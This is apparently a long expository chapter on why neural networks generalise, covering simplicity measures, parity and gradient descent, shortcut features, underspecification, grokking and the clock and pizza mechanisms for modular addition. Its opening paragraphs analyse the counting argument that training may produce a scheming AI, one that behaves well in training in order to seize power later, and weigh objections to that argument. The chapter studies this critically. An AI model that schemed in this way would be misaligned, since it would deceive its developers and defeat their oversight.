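The same question comes up in discussions of AI risk, where some researchers worry that training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training only in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines a counting argument for this. A model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well for now, but few goals are ones its developers intended. If schemers far outnumber other models among those that could perform well in training, training seems likely to produce a schemer.

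Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that this reasoning would also prove that neural networks cannot generalise. There are 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 test images in ten classes, and nearly all of them are correct on only about 10% of the images. If we predicted by counting labellings, we would expect a network that fits its training images to do no better than chance on new ones, but networks routinely do much better.

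Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was among those who replied that Belrose and Pope's example refutes only an argument that counts functions. They said a better argument would count settings of the weights, or weight each possibility by its simplicity, and that a schemer's goal might still be favoured if it is simpler to specify than the intended one. The reply is fair in that the example does not show that schemers take up little weight space. But it also means that showing there are many possible schemers is no longer enough, and someone would have to show that they take up a lot of weight space.

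Even that would not settle what training produces. For the single neuron with three training examples, two functions fit, so counting functions gives "always 0" a probability of 50%. Weighting them by volume raises it to 93%. Gradient descent with logistic loss and a small enough learning rate ends at "always 0" every time if it runs for long enough. This follows from the margin theorem of the last section, with b treated as the weight on an input that is always 1. Gradient descent and volume happen to favour the same function here, but they agreed less well on 30 MNIST images, where the trained networks were about twice as accurate as the typical network that fit the images.

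A counting argument about goals therefore requires the volume of each kind of model and some idea of which ones the search can reach. Nobody has measured either for anything as complicated as a goal. Scherlis and Belrose's methods estimate the volume around a trained network, so they cannot by themselves give the total volume of all the schemers that training might have produced instead.

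## What "simple" means, and where the preference fails

In the claim that training might favour a schemer's goal because it is simpler, "simple" means "short to describe". Most results so far concern other kinds of simplicity, such as low rank, low frequency or a small norm. These often go together, but a function can be simple in one sense and complex in another.

### Measures that disagree

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long programs but can exceed the differences between short ones. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes such as the Lempel-Ziv measure from the last section, which detect only some regularities. For example, the first 128 binary digits of π would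 score about as high as 128 coin tosses, although a short program can print those digits.

The table compares two functions of 50 bits on this and four other measures. One is a parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of 25 particular bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The other is a weighted sum of all 50 bits, with a separate arbitrary weight for each.

| Measure | Parity of 25 particular bits | Sum with 50 arbitrary weights |
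|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | A line of code, plus 50 bits to say which inputs count | About 500 bits, at ten bits per weight |
| Inputs used | 25 | 50 |
| Rank (how many different weighted sums of the inputs a network needs) | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | Very high, because flipping any of the 25 bits flips the output | Low, because flipping one bit changes the output slightly |
| Norm of the weights | Large, because one flipped bit has to swing the output all the way | Small |

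The parity is simpler when measured by program length or number of inputs used, but the sum is simpler when measured by frequency or norm. Gradient descent learns the sum easily because the loss of a linear model is a convex quadratic. Experiments described below suggest that it makes no progress on parities of this size. Description length is therefore a poor guide to what training will find for this pair of functions.

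Nobody has established which measure of simplicity, if any, is the right one. Simon and colleagues list Kolmogorov complexity, circuit complexity (the number of elementary operations needed to compute a function), weight norm and "something else" as candidates for what training minimises. They also ask where this minimisation would be exact and where only approximate, and whether the tidy features and circuits that interpretability researchers find would be its solutions. They think learning is probably some form of compression, but say someone still has to show how the architecture and training process carry it out.

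### Training as a search for short programs

Some researchers conjecture that program length is the relevant measure of simplicity after all, and that deep learning works because training amounts to a search for a short program that explains the data. The idea has circulated for years in AI companies and among people who study the internals of networks.

The conjecture is modeled on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. The ideal predictor uses every program that reproduces the data so far, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the length of that predictor's program. No computer can run the ideal predictor, and even approximations take exponential time. If the conjecture is right, gradient descent does something similar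 with far less computation.

The best evidence comes from networks whose mechanisms people have worked out. One image classifier detects cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and it reuses the same edge detectors for many other objects, much as a program reuses a subroutine. Small networks trained on modular addition can go from memorising answers to computing them by a general method.

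The number of neurons needed to approximate an arbitrary function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But if a modest number of logic gates can compute a function, so can a network with a modest number of neurons. Networks of practical size do well on tasks involving photographs and text, so the functions behind these tasks probably have efficient programs.

The random-label experiment fits the conjecture too, but it fits the rival accounts equally well. Under the conjecture, the search generalises from real labels because they have a short explanation, and memorises random labels because they have none shorter than a list of the labels themselves. A search that preferred low-frequency functions would also generalise on real photographs and have to memorise random labels. People have fully decoded only a few networks, most of them small, so nobody knows how typical the program-like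 ones are.

It is also hard to define "program" for a set of continuous weights. A lookup table and a general method for adding numbers can give the same answers on every input in a finite range, so the function alone does not determine the program, and the definition has to involve the weights. But weights can change gradually from a setting that implements one program to a setting that implements another, with no obvious point where the switch happens. Until somebody finds a definition that accounts for this, the conjecture is too vague to prove or refute.

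Cryptography limits this preference for short programs. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, perhaps 128 bits long, whose outputs no feasible algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. If gradient descent could learn such a function from examples in a reasonable time, it would break the function's security. So training can find, at most, the short programs that some feasible search could find. Parity is a more specific test of gradient descent, because other algorithms learn it quickly.

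### Why a nearly right parity is no help

Suppose each example is a list of n bits, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s in k secret positions is odd or even. With n = 50, there are 19,600 ways to choose the secret positions when k = 3, and about 10 billion when k = 10.

Very little data settles the choice. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 20 examples will nearly always leave a single candidate for k = 3, and 40 will do so for k = 10. The computation needn't be long either. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, every example is a linear equation in 50 unknowns, and a computer can solve 60 such equations almost instantly. (This trick breaks down if some of the labels are wrong.)

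Gradient descent does badly on parity because getting only some of the secret bits right doesn't improve the network's accuracy. Suppose the secret bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the network computes the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. Its answer is right whenever bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with no correct bits is also right half the time. With the weighted sum, however, a network that has 49 of the 50 weights right is already close to the answer, and its loss is lower as a result.

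Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem about how much the gradient depends on which function is the target. Take any setting of the weights, and let the target vary over a collection H of functions that are uncorrelated with one another, as different parities are. Then the variance of the gradient across targets satisfies

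Var ≤ G² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions in the collection and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights.

With squared-error loss, the reason is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. The target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the network's sensitivity to each weight. Uncorrelated targets behave like perpendicular directions, so the squares of these correlations, summed over all weights and targets, add up to at most G². Among 19,600 parities the average is at most G²/19,600 per target, so the choice of target typically shifts the gradient by at most about G/140. At k = 10 the figure is about G/100,000. The rest of the gradient is the same whatever the secret bits are.

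The theorem applies to every architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of a random subset of d bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to compute any such parity. As d increased, accuracy after a fixed amount of training dropped, and around d = 30 the network did no better than chance within any reasonable training time. Training fails because the gradient contains too little information about the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that poor minima and saddle points do not seem to be responsible.

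### Progress that the loss does not show

Gradient descent can learn a parity when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained a variety of networks on parities of k out of n bits, with n up to 30 and k up to 4. The networks learned them in a number of steps that grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Theorists had already proved a lower bound of this general form for methods that, like gradient descent, learn from approximate averages over the data. The networks came close to this bound even though nothing in their design indicated that only a few bits mattered.

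With n = 50 and k = 3, accuracy stays at 50% for a long time and then jumps to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues show that the search makes steady progress throughout, although neither the loss nor the accuracy reflects it. The process could be mistaken for a random search, which would take roughly as long to find the right bits.

A single ReLU neuron illustrates how. Each bit is 1 or −1, so the label is the product of the k secret bits. The neuron has 51 inputs, all with weight 1, and the loss rewards outputs with the same sign as the label. The average push on a weight is the average of label × input, counting only examples where the neuron is active. This average is larger for the secret bits than for the others. The table gives exact values, rounded, for even k, and the number of examples needed for sampling noise to shrink to the size of the push on a secret bit.

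| k | Possible sets | Push on a secret bit | Push on any other bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 249,900 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 18,009,460 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

The gradient distinguishes the secret bits from the rest by a factor of 49 at k = 2 and about 9 at k = 6, but the signal becomes extremely faint as k grows. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the gradients on the secret bits and on the rest a Fourier gap. The weights on the secret bits gradually grow larger than the others, and accuracy stays at chance until they dominate.

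These lower bounds apply only to training methods that receive averages with some error. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are chosen carefully, though without knowledge of the secret bits. So some forms of gradient descent can learn large parities, but this result depends on an elaborate starting point and gives no reason to expect the same from ordinary random weights.

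An easier way to help the search is to train on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used sets of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and labelled each set with the parity of its k slopes. They trained two systems to learn this same function. One trained for 20,000 steps on the final label alone, while the other trained for only 2,500 steps with the slope of each line as an extra target. The advantage of the extra targets grew rapidly with k, until training on the final label alone made no progress.

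This agrees with the earlier conjecture about leaps, under which a function with a longer formula can be faster to learn. Gradient descent seems to prefer functions it can reach through a series of improvements. Many of these also have short descriptions, which may be why the program-length conjecture looks plausible.

### When a shortcut stops paying

Even when training finds a simple rule, it may be the wrong one. Suppose a network has to sort bird photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the training set appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label fairly well and is much easier to recognise than the shape of a beak or foot. A network that relies on the background will do badly on a duck in a field. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

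*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) made this concern prominent. In its experiments, networks ignored complex features whenever a simple one was available. The paper presents excessive simplicity bias as a cause of poor performance on changed data and of adversarial vulnerability, the tendency of networks to make mistakes when someone deliberately alters an input very slightly. But every feature in those datasets predicted the label perfectly, so using the complex ones could not improve accuracy, as it could in the bird example, where the background is sometimes misleading.

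Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a trade-off between two costs. Imagine sending somebody the labels of N images that they already have. You can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total length of the message is

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule p, and the sum adds up the cost of each correct label y given its image x. A label to which the rule gives probability ½ costs one bit, and a label that it predicts with certainty costs nothing. This is the minimum description length principle, and the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

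Suppose a rule based on background takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If each rule's confidence matches its accuracy, encoding a label takes 0.469 bits on average with the background rule and 0.081 with the shape rule. For fewer than about 38 images, sending the labels with no rule gives the shortest message. From there to about 2,500 images, the background rule does. Beyond that, the shape rule does, because it saves 0.388 bits per image and the total saving exceeds the 980 extra bits needed to describe it. If the background rule were right only 80% of the time, the shape rule would give the shortest message beyond about 1,500 images.

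The formula resembles the free energy in the last section, with a fixed penalty for the rule in place of λ log n. Its advantage is that Marty and colleagues found a way to estimate the penalties and test the predicted switch.

To estimate L(p) for a feature, they shuffled all the other features so that only this one was informative, and trained networks on increasing amounts of data. They added up the extra bits the networks needed to encode new labels before learning the feature fully. A feature that networks learn from a handful of examples has a low L(p).

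The networks were trained to classify handwritten digits as below or above 5. The colour of each digit was a simple but unreliable clue. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. Further experiments added a watermark at the edge of the image. It was a very reliable clue, but the networks could use it only by memorising a bank of random patterns. In these experiments, the networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more.

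Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier, as in the bird example, while the theory predicted that adding patterns to the bank of watermarks would delay the switch away from shape. The main discrepancy was that the theory predicts a sudden switch, whereas the networks changed gradually, using a mixture of features in between.

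The watermark result suggests that more data does not always cure shortcuts. In medical imaging, the watermark might be a quirk of a particular hospital's scanner that predicts a diagnosis in the training data but not at a new hospital. A network trained on a moderate amount of data may not learn such a complicated clue and may rely on signs of the disease itself. Given more data from the same hospitals, it could learn the quirks and become less reliable elsewhere.

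The correlation is impressive, but it does not show that networks minimise program length. The complexity measure is based on how quickly the networks learn each feature, so "simple" here means "easy for this kind of network to learn". This can differ greatly from program length, as it does on parity. Naming three secret bits out of 50 takes only 15 bits, but a network that stays at chance for 100,000 examples would score about 100,000 bits. Marty and colleagues also assume that each candidate rule uses its own separate feature, whereas in real tasks many features each help a little and interact. The test images were partly artificial for the same reason.

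### Which tasks benefit

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied larger networks and natural photographs. They used versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and adjusted the strength of the bias by making the ReLUs smoother or, in transformers, by rescaling the weights of certain layers.

Chang and colleagues first had to improve the measurement. Earlier studies moved gradually from one image to another and recorded how much the output changed along the way, treating large changes as a sign of complexity. This confuses complexity with size. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the straight line 10x rises by 10, while the wave 0.1 sin(20x) moves up and down by a total of only about 1.3, so the line would count as more complex. They instead compared the network's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with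 its sensitivity to fine detail. In one CLIP model, smoothing the ReLUs raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure barely moved from 0.31. In a larger model the ratio rose less steadily.

After further training on particular tasks, the models with a stronger bias toward simplicity did better on images that differed from the training set, such as wildlife camera photographs. They also held up better against adversarial attacks designed for a different model, but the more complex models held up better against attacks designed for the model being attacked. Transformers generally needed less strengthening of the bias than the older ResNet design, and sometimes did best with a weaker bias, probably because theirs was already stronger.

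The result on attacks fits the warnings from 2020, but the result on changed images seems to contradict them. A plausible explanation is that the simple feature was the one that stopped working in the constructed datasets, whereas broad shapes in photographs may survive a change of camera or location better than fine texture does. This is a guess, because Chang and colleagues report correlations, and smoothing a ReLU may affect more than simplicity. The best strength of the bias does depend on the task. Teney and colleagues, whom Chang and colleagues cite, reach the same conclusion for smaller networks and find that the choice of activation function (the ReLU or its replacement) has a large effect on the strength of the bias.

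### Equal scores, different behaviour

A preference for simplicity also doesn't determine which solution training finds when several are about equally simple. Suppose that colour and shape each predict the label 90% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and are equally easy to learn. A network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape will give the same answer on only 82% of test images from the same source, but both will score 90%, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. If the link between colour and label then reverses, the colour network's score will fall to 10% while the shape network's stays at 90%.

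Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained networks repeatedly on the same data, changing only details such as the random seed, in areas including image recognition, medical imaging and language. The networks scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as deliberately degraded photographs.

Small random variations at the start of training could well produce such differences. If two features are equally easy to learn, a small random lead may grow, as it does between heads in linear attention, and determine which feature the network relies on. The choice of optimiser can also matter, as in the comparison of SGD with Muon.

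Marty and colleagues could tell which feature a network was using by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and measuring how far accuracy fell. This method requires knowing which features to shuffle, and they knew because they had made the images. Nobody has a complete list of the features in ordinary photographs or text, so finding out which ones a network relies on may require looking at its mechanism.

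## Small networks whose solutions have been worked out

Researchers have worked out the mechanisms of a few small networks almost completely. The most studied task is addition modulo p, in which the network is given two numbers and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 12, for example, the answer for 10 and 5 is 3.

### Learning long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations like this one. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing indicates that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half was hardly better than chance for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by about a million.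 Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the networks trained on 25–30% of a harder table, for combining reorderings of five objects, removing one more percent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. The networks never generalised on a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

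Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all of the training pairs correctly, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also answered nearly all the others correctly. Memorised answers would not help with unseen pairs, so Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network to find its method.

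### How the network adds

The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. It places the number a at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is a whole number, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97).

The next step adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

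cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3 and 5, the identities give (0.62, 0.78), the point at 51.4° that represents the number 1. A full turn leads back to the same point, so taking the remainder needs no separate step. The identities require multiplying coordinates, which the attention and ReLU layers do approximately.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

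cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the right answer. By the same kind of identity, this score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates from the previous step, so the last layer can compute it with fixed weights. For 3 + 5, the answer 1 scores 1.00 and the answer 2 scores 0.62.

That is a narrow lead, and with k = 1 it shrinks as p grows. At p = 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds scores from several frequencies, as in the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

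| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Only the right answer scores well at every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total score would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

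### Checking the explanation

A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also examined the weights. The weights that place numbers on circles contain only six noticeable frequencies, and the later layers use five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their total size left over.

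The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network to see whether it still worked, a technique called ablation. Assigning equal probability to each of 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove every other frequency from the scores | 0.00000007 |
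| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last row is the most convincing, because without those ten patterns the network does worse than guessing. Keeping only the five frequencies lowers the loss, so the other frequencies were mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used the same method but with different sets of three or four frequencies.

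Nanda and colleagues showed what the ReLU layer computes but not how the ReLUs compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained the layer as a form of numerical integration and backed the explanation with a formal proof.

### Why training moves on from memorising

When the network has only memorised its examples, the training loss is already close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. But Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which also shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. This shrinking continues after the gradient has almost vanished, so a solution with large weights can't stay unchanged.

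Suppose that in the two-weight network, each step of size 0.1 also shrinks both weights by 0.01%. A search that has reached (4, 0.5) then slides along the hyperbola ab = 2 towards (1.41, 1.41), where a² + b² is smallest, while the loss stays near zero. The difference a² − b² halves about every 3,500 steps. In a larger network, the solutions along the way can compute different functions, so test accuracy can change while the training loss does not.

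Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak decay has these two stages in general. The search first follows the ordinary path to a solution. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, it begins to drift towards smaller weights. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved a similar result and used it to predict how the first layer of a two-layer network changes after memorising. Simulated training with the predicted gradients reproduced the late generalisation.

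This explains the delay, but small weights help on new data only if the general method needs less weight than memorising. With many examples it usually does, because each memorised pair requires more weight, while the circular method needs the same weight however many pairs it covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, credits this account to Varma and colleagues, who in 2023 used it to predict two new effects and then observed both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on far fewer examples. In semi-grokking, the two methods need about the same weight and the network reaches middling test accuracy. The trade-off resembles the one between background and shape in the bird photographs, with weight size in place of description length.

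Because they knew the final mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could also track how it formed. At each stage of training, they measured the loss using only the five key frequencies, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and the key frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, the circular mechanism gradually took over, though neither the training loss nor the test loss showed this. The test loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. As with parity, steady progress preceded the sudden improvement. These measurements require knowing the key frequencies, which come from the finished network, so nobody could have used them to forecast the drop.

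Two papers try to predict the timing of grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives that if weights shrink at a constant rate, the delay is the logarithm of the ratio between the weight sizes of the memorising and general solutions, divided by that rate. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay, and across 293 runs it roughly did. The theory also predicts no delay when the general solution has the larger weights, which was the case in all 15 runs on sparse parity. In the 297 runs of *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), doubling the weight decay cut the time to generalise by only about a third. Some of the difference may arise because this paper measured time from the start of training, while the first measured only the gap after memorising. Halving the share of the table used for training quadrupled the time to generalise.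 The second paper's formula left about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their division run. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation (a technique for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay). *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) partly reconciles these results. Networks with enough data can generalise without regularisation. With slightly less data, they sometimes start to improve and then stop, because rounding errors turn the gradients of many examples into exact zeros. Networks can in principle improve without weight decay because cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the weights, often towards wider margins. Other theories describe grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich training.

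Shrinking weights do not always coincide with generalisation either. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 and found that its weights were still growing when the test loss fell sharply. Weight decay was already removing unneeded frequencies from each neuron, while the gradient enlarged the useful one. Shrinking dominated only in a final, slower stage.

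Grokking also does not always occur. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attributed these results to the size of the weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of network sizes that reliably show the delay narrows as p grows. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

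### Clocks and pizzas

A network can add correctly without using Nanda and colleagues' method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second method among them. They call the first method the clock. The second, the pizza, also puts numbers on circles, but then takes the point midway between the two positions:

midpoint = cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (the point at angle πk(a + b)/p)

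All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to work out which line it is on. To do that it must double the angle of the midpoint. It can do this roughly with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The score for each answer is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the factor is 0.62, so the answer 1 scores 0.62 and the answer 2 scores 0.39. For 2 + 6, which has the same sum, the factor is 0.22, and the scores fall to 0.22 and 0.14. This is because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines cross. The network needs other circles to get such pairs right.

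Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart by experiment. In one network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. When they kept only the three main circles, that network's accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network still scored 100%.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also found that the method a network learns depends on the strength of its attention. The clock requires multiplying inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza requires only ReLUs. As attention was made gradually stronger, the learned method changed sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before this change, probably because widening a network makes its ReLU layers more powerful but does little for attention.

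Many of the networks used neither method cleanly. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% of those with one layer passed a strict test for circular positions, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest placed numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. A full explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another that does the same task perfectly.

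McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the solutions differ less than they seem to. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each neuron narrows the answer down to a set of numbers. With p = 7 and k = 2, the wave cos(2πkx/p) is positive only at 0, 3 and 4, so a neuron that follows it can respond to those three answers. Neurons at other frequencies pick out other sets, and only the right answer is in enough of them.

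They proved that a few random frequencies are enough. If each frequency contributes at most 1 to an answer's score, their formula gives six frequencies at p = 113 at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer's score 0.6 or more above every other. A modulus ten times larger needs eight for a similar lead. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, for both clock and pizza networks. Sine waves also fitted nearly all the first-layer neurons in networks with one to four layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that the clock and the pizza reach the same geometric map by different intermediate steps.

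Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The description they share helps predict how many frequencies a new network will have, but predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza.

### From explanations to proofs

A good enough explanation of how a network works should make it possible to prove how accurate the network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests this idea on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. But this takes 16.8 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63, and it quickly becomes impractical for longer lists.

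An explanation of how a network works can shorten the proof of its accuracy. For addition modulo 7, the three-frequency formula scores the right answer 3.5 higher than any other for all 49 pairs. If the network's scores always differ from the formula's by less than 1.75, all 49 of its answers must be correct. One can prove this without running the network on any pair, but doing so requires bounding the difference from the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure as using the weights and the explanation to build a checking program that returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach.

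Shorter proofs tend to give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues found that understanding more of the mechanism allowed shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to what the network does gave tighter bounds. The tightness of a bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, which is useful because people are easily satisfied by a neat one.

The main obstacle was the small errors left over after the explanation, which have no pattern. Suppose ten such errors can each shift the lead by up to 0.4. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 4.0, more than the 3.5 available, even though errors of random sign would usually add up to about 1.3 at most. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical cases instead of guarantees about the worst one. Their networks had only attention and no ReLU layers. The researchers could not shorten one part of the proof much, and they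 learned nothing new from the proofs about how the networks worked.

### Deriving the circles from the training rule

Taking a trained network apart does not explain why gradient descent produced circles. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), by Morwani and colleagues, gave a partial answer for networks with one hidden layer. It showed that in the solution with the widest margin, each neuron is a wave of a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency. The result holds only under an unusual way of measuring the size of the weights, and it does not show that training reaches this solution.

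Later work studies how training reaches these solutions. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied two-layer networks with very small starting weights, in which most neurons are inactive at first. Training alternates between plateaus, while inactive neurons turn in a useful direction, and sudden drops in the loss, when some of them start to grow. They derived that a network whose neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLUs learns waves one frequency at a time, starting with the frequency that is strongest in the encoding of the numbers. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved a similar result for longer sequences and for operations other than addition. These networks learn one component at a time, as deep linear networks do, but on a task that no linear network can do.

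Squaring makes the mathematics easier because of the identity

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

If a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the sum, the result contains the product of the two waves, and therefore a wave in a + b. He and colleagues used this to explain how individual neurons settle on one frequency. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow at the same time. The frequency that starts larger, with its incoming and outgoing waves better aligned, grows faster and takes over. In their setup each number has its own input, which makes all frequencies equally strong in the input code, so the random start determines which one takes over.

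To check that squaring was a reasonable stand-in for ReLUs, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLUs and then replaced them with squares. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares but fell to about 4% with cubes, which is what guessing among 23 answers gives. This test covers only the finished network, so it doesn't show that training with squares would follow the same path.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that writing the weights as waves from the start assumes part of what an analysis should explain. It instead derives the waves from statistics of the training examples, and the same approach can predict the structure of weights on a few other tasks. So theorists can now derive the circular solution from gradient descent, but only for two-layer networks, usually with small starting weights and squares in place of ReLUs. These derivations do not yet cover the transformer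 of Nanda and colleagues, which has working attention and was trained on 30% of the pairs.

### What made these networks readable

The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run the network on all of them and check every output. They also already knew that waves are the natural way to describe addition that wraps round, which gave them a reason to apply a Fourier transform to the weights. The raw weights look random, but their transform has a handful of tall spikes. Researchers who didn't know to try this would have had much more trouble recognising the network's method.

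Strong weight decay removed most of the memorisation that would otherwise have obscured the mechanism. Power and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that the structure was easier to see in networks trained with strong weight decay. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped training when the network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, they would have found mostly memorisation.

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis of a network trained on addition modulo p needed significant manual effort, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Several groups have since spent years on the same task, but some basic facts about the networks' solutions remain unexplained. A network with one hidden layer and a separate fixed input for each number uses about p/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues discovered that it uses only a handful if it has a second hidden layer or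 learns its own encoding of the numbers, but they do not know why.

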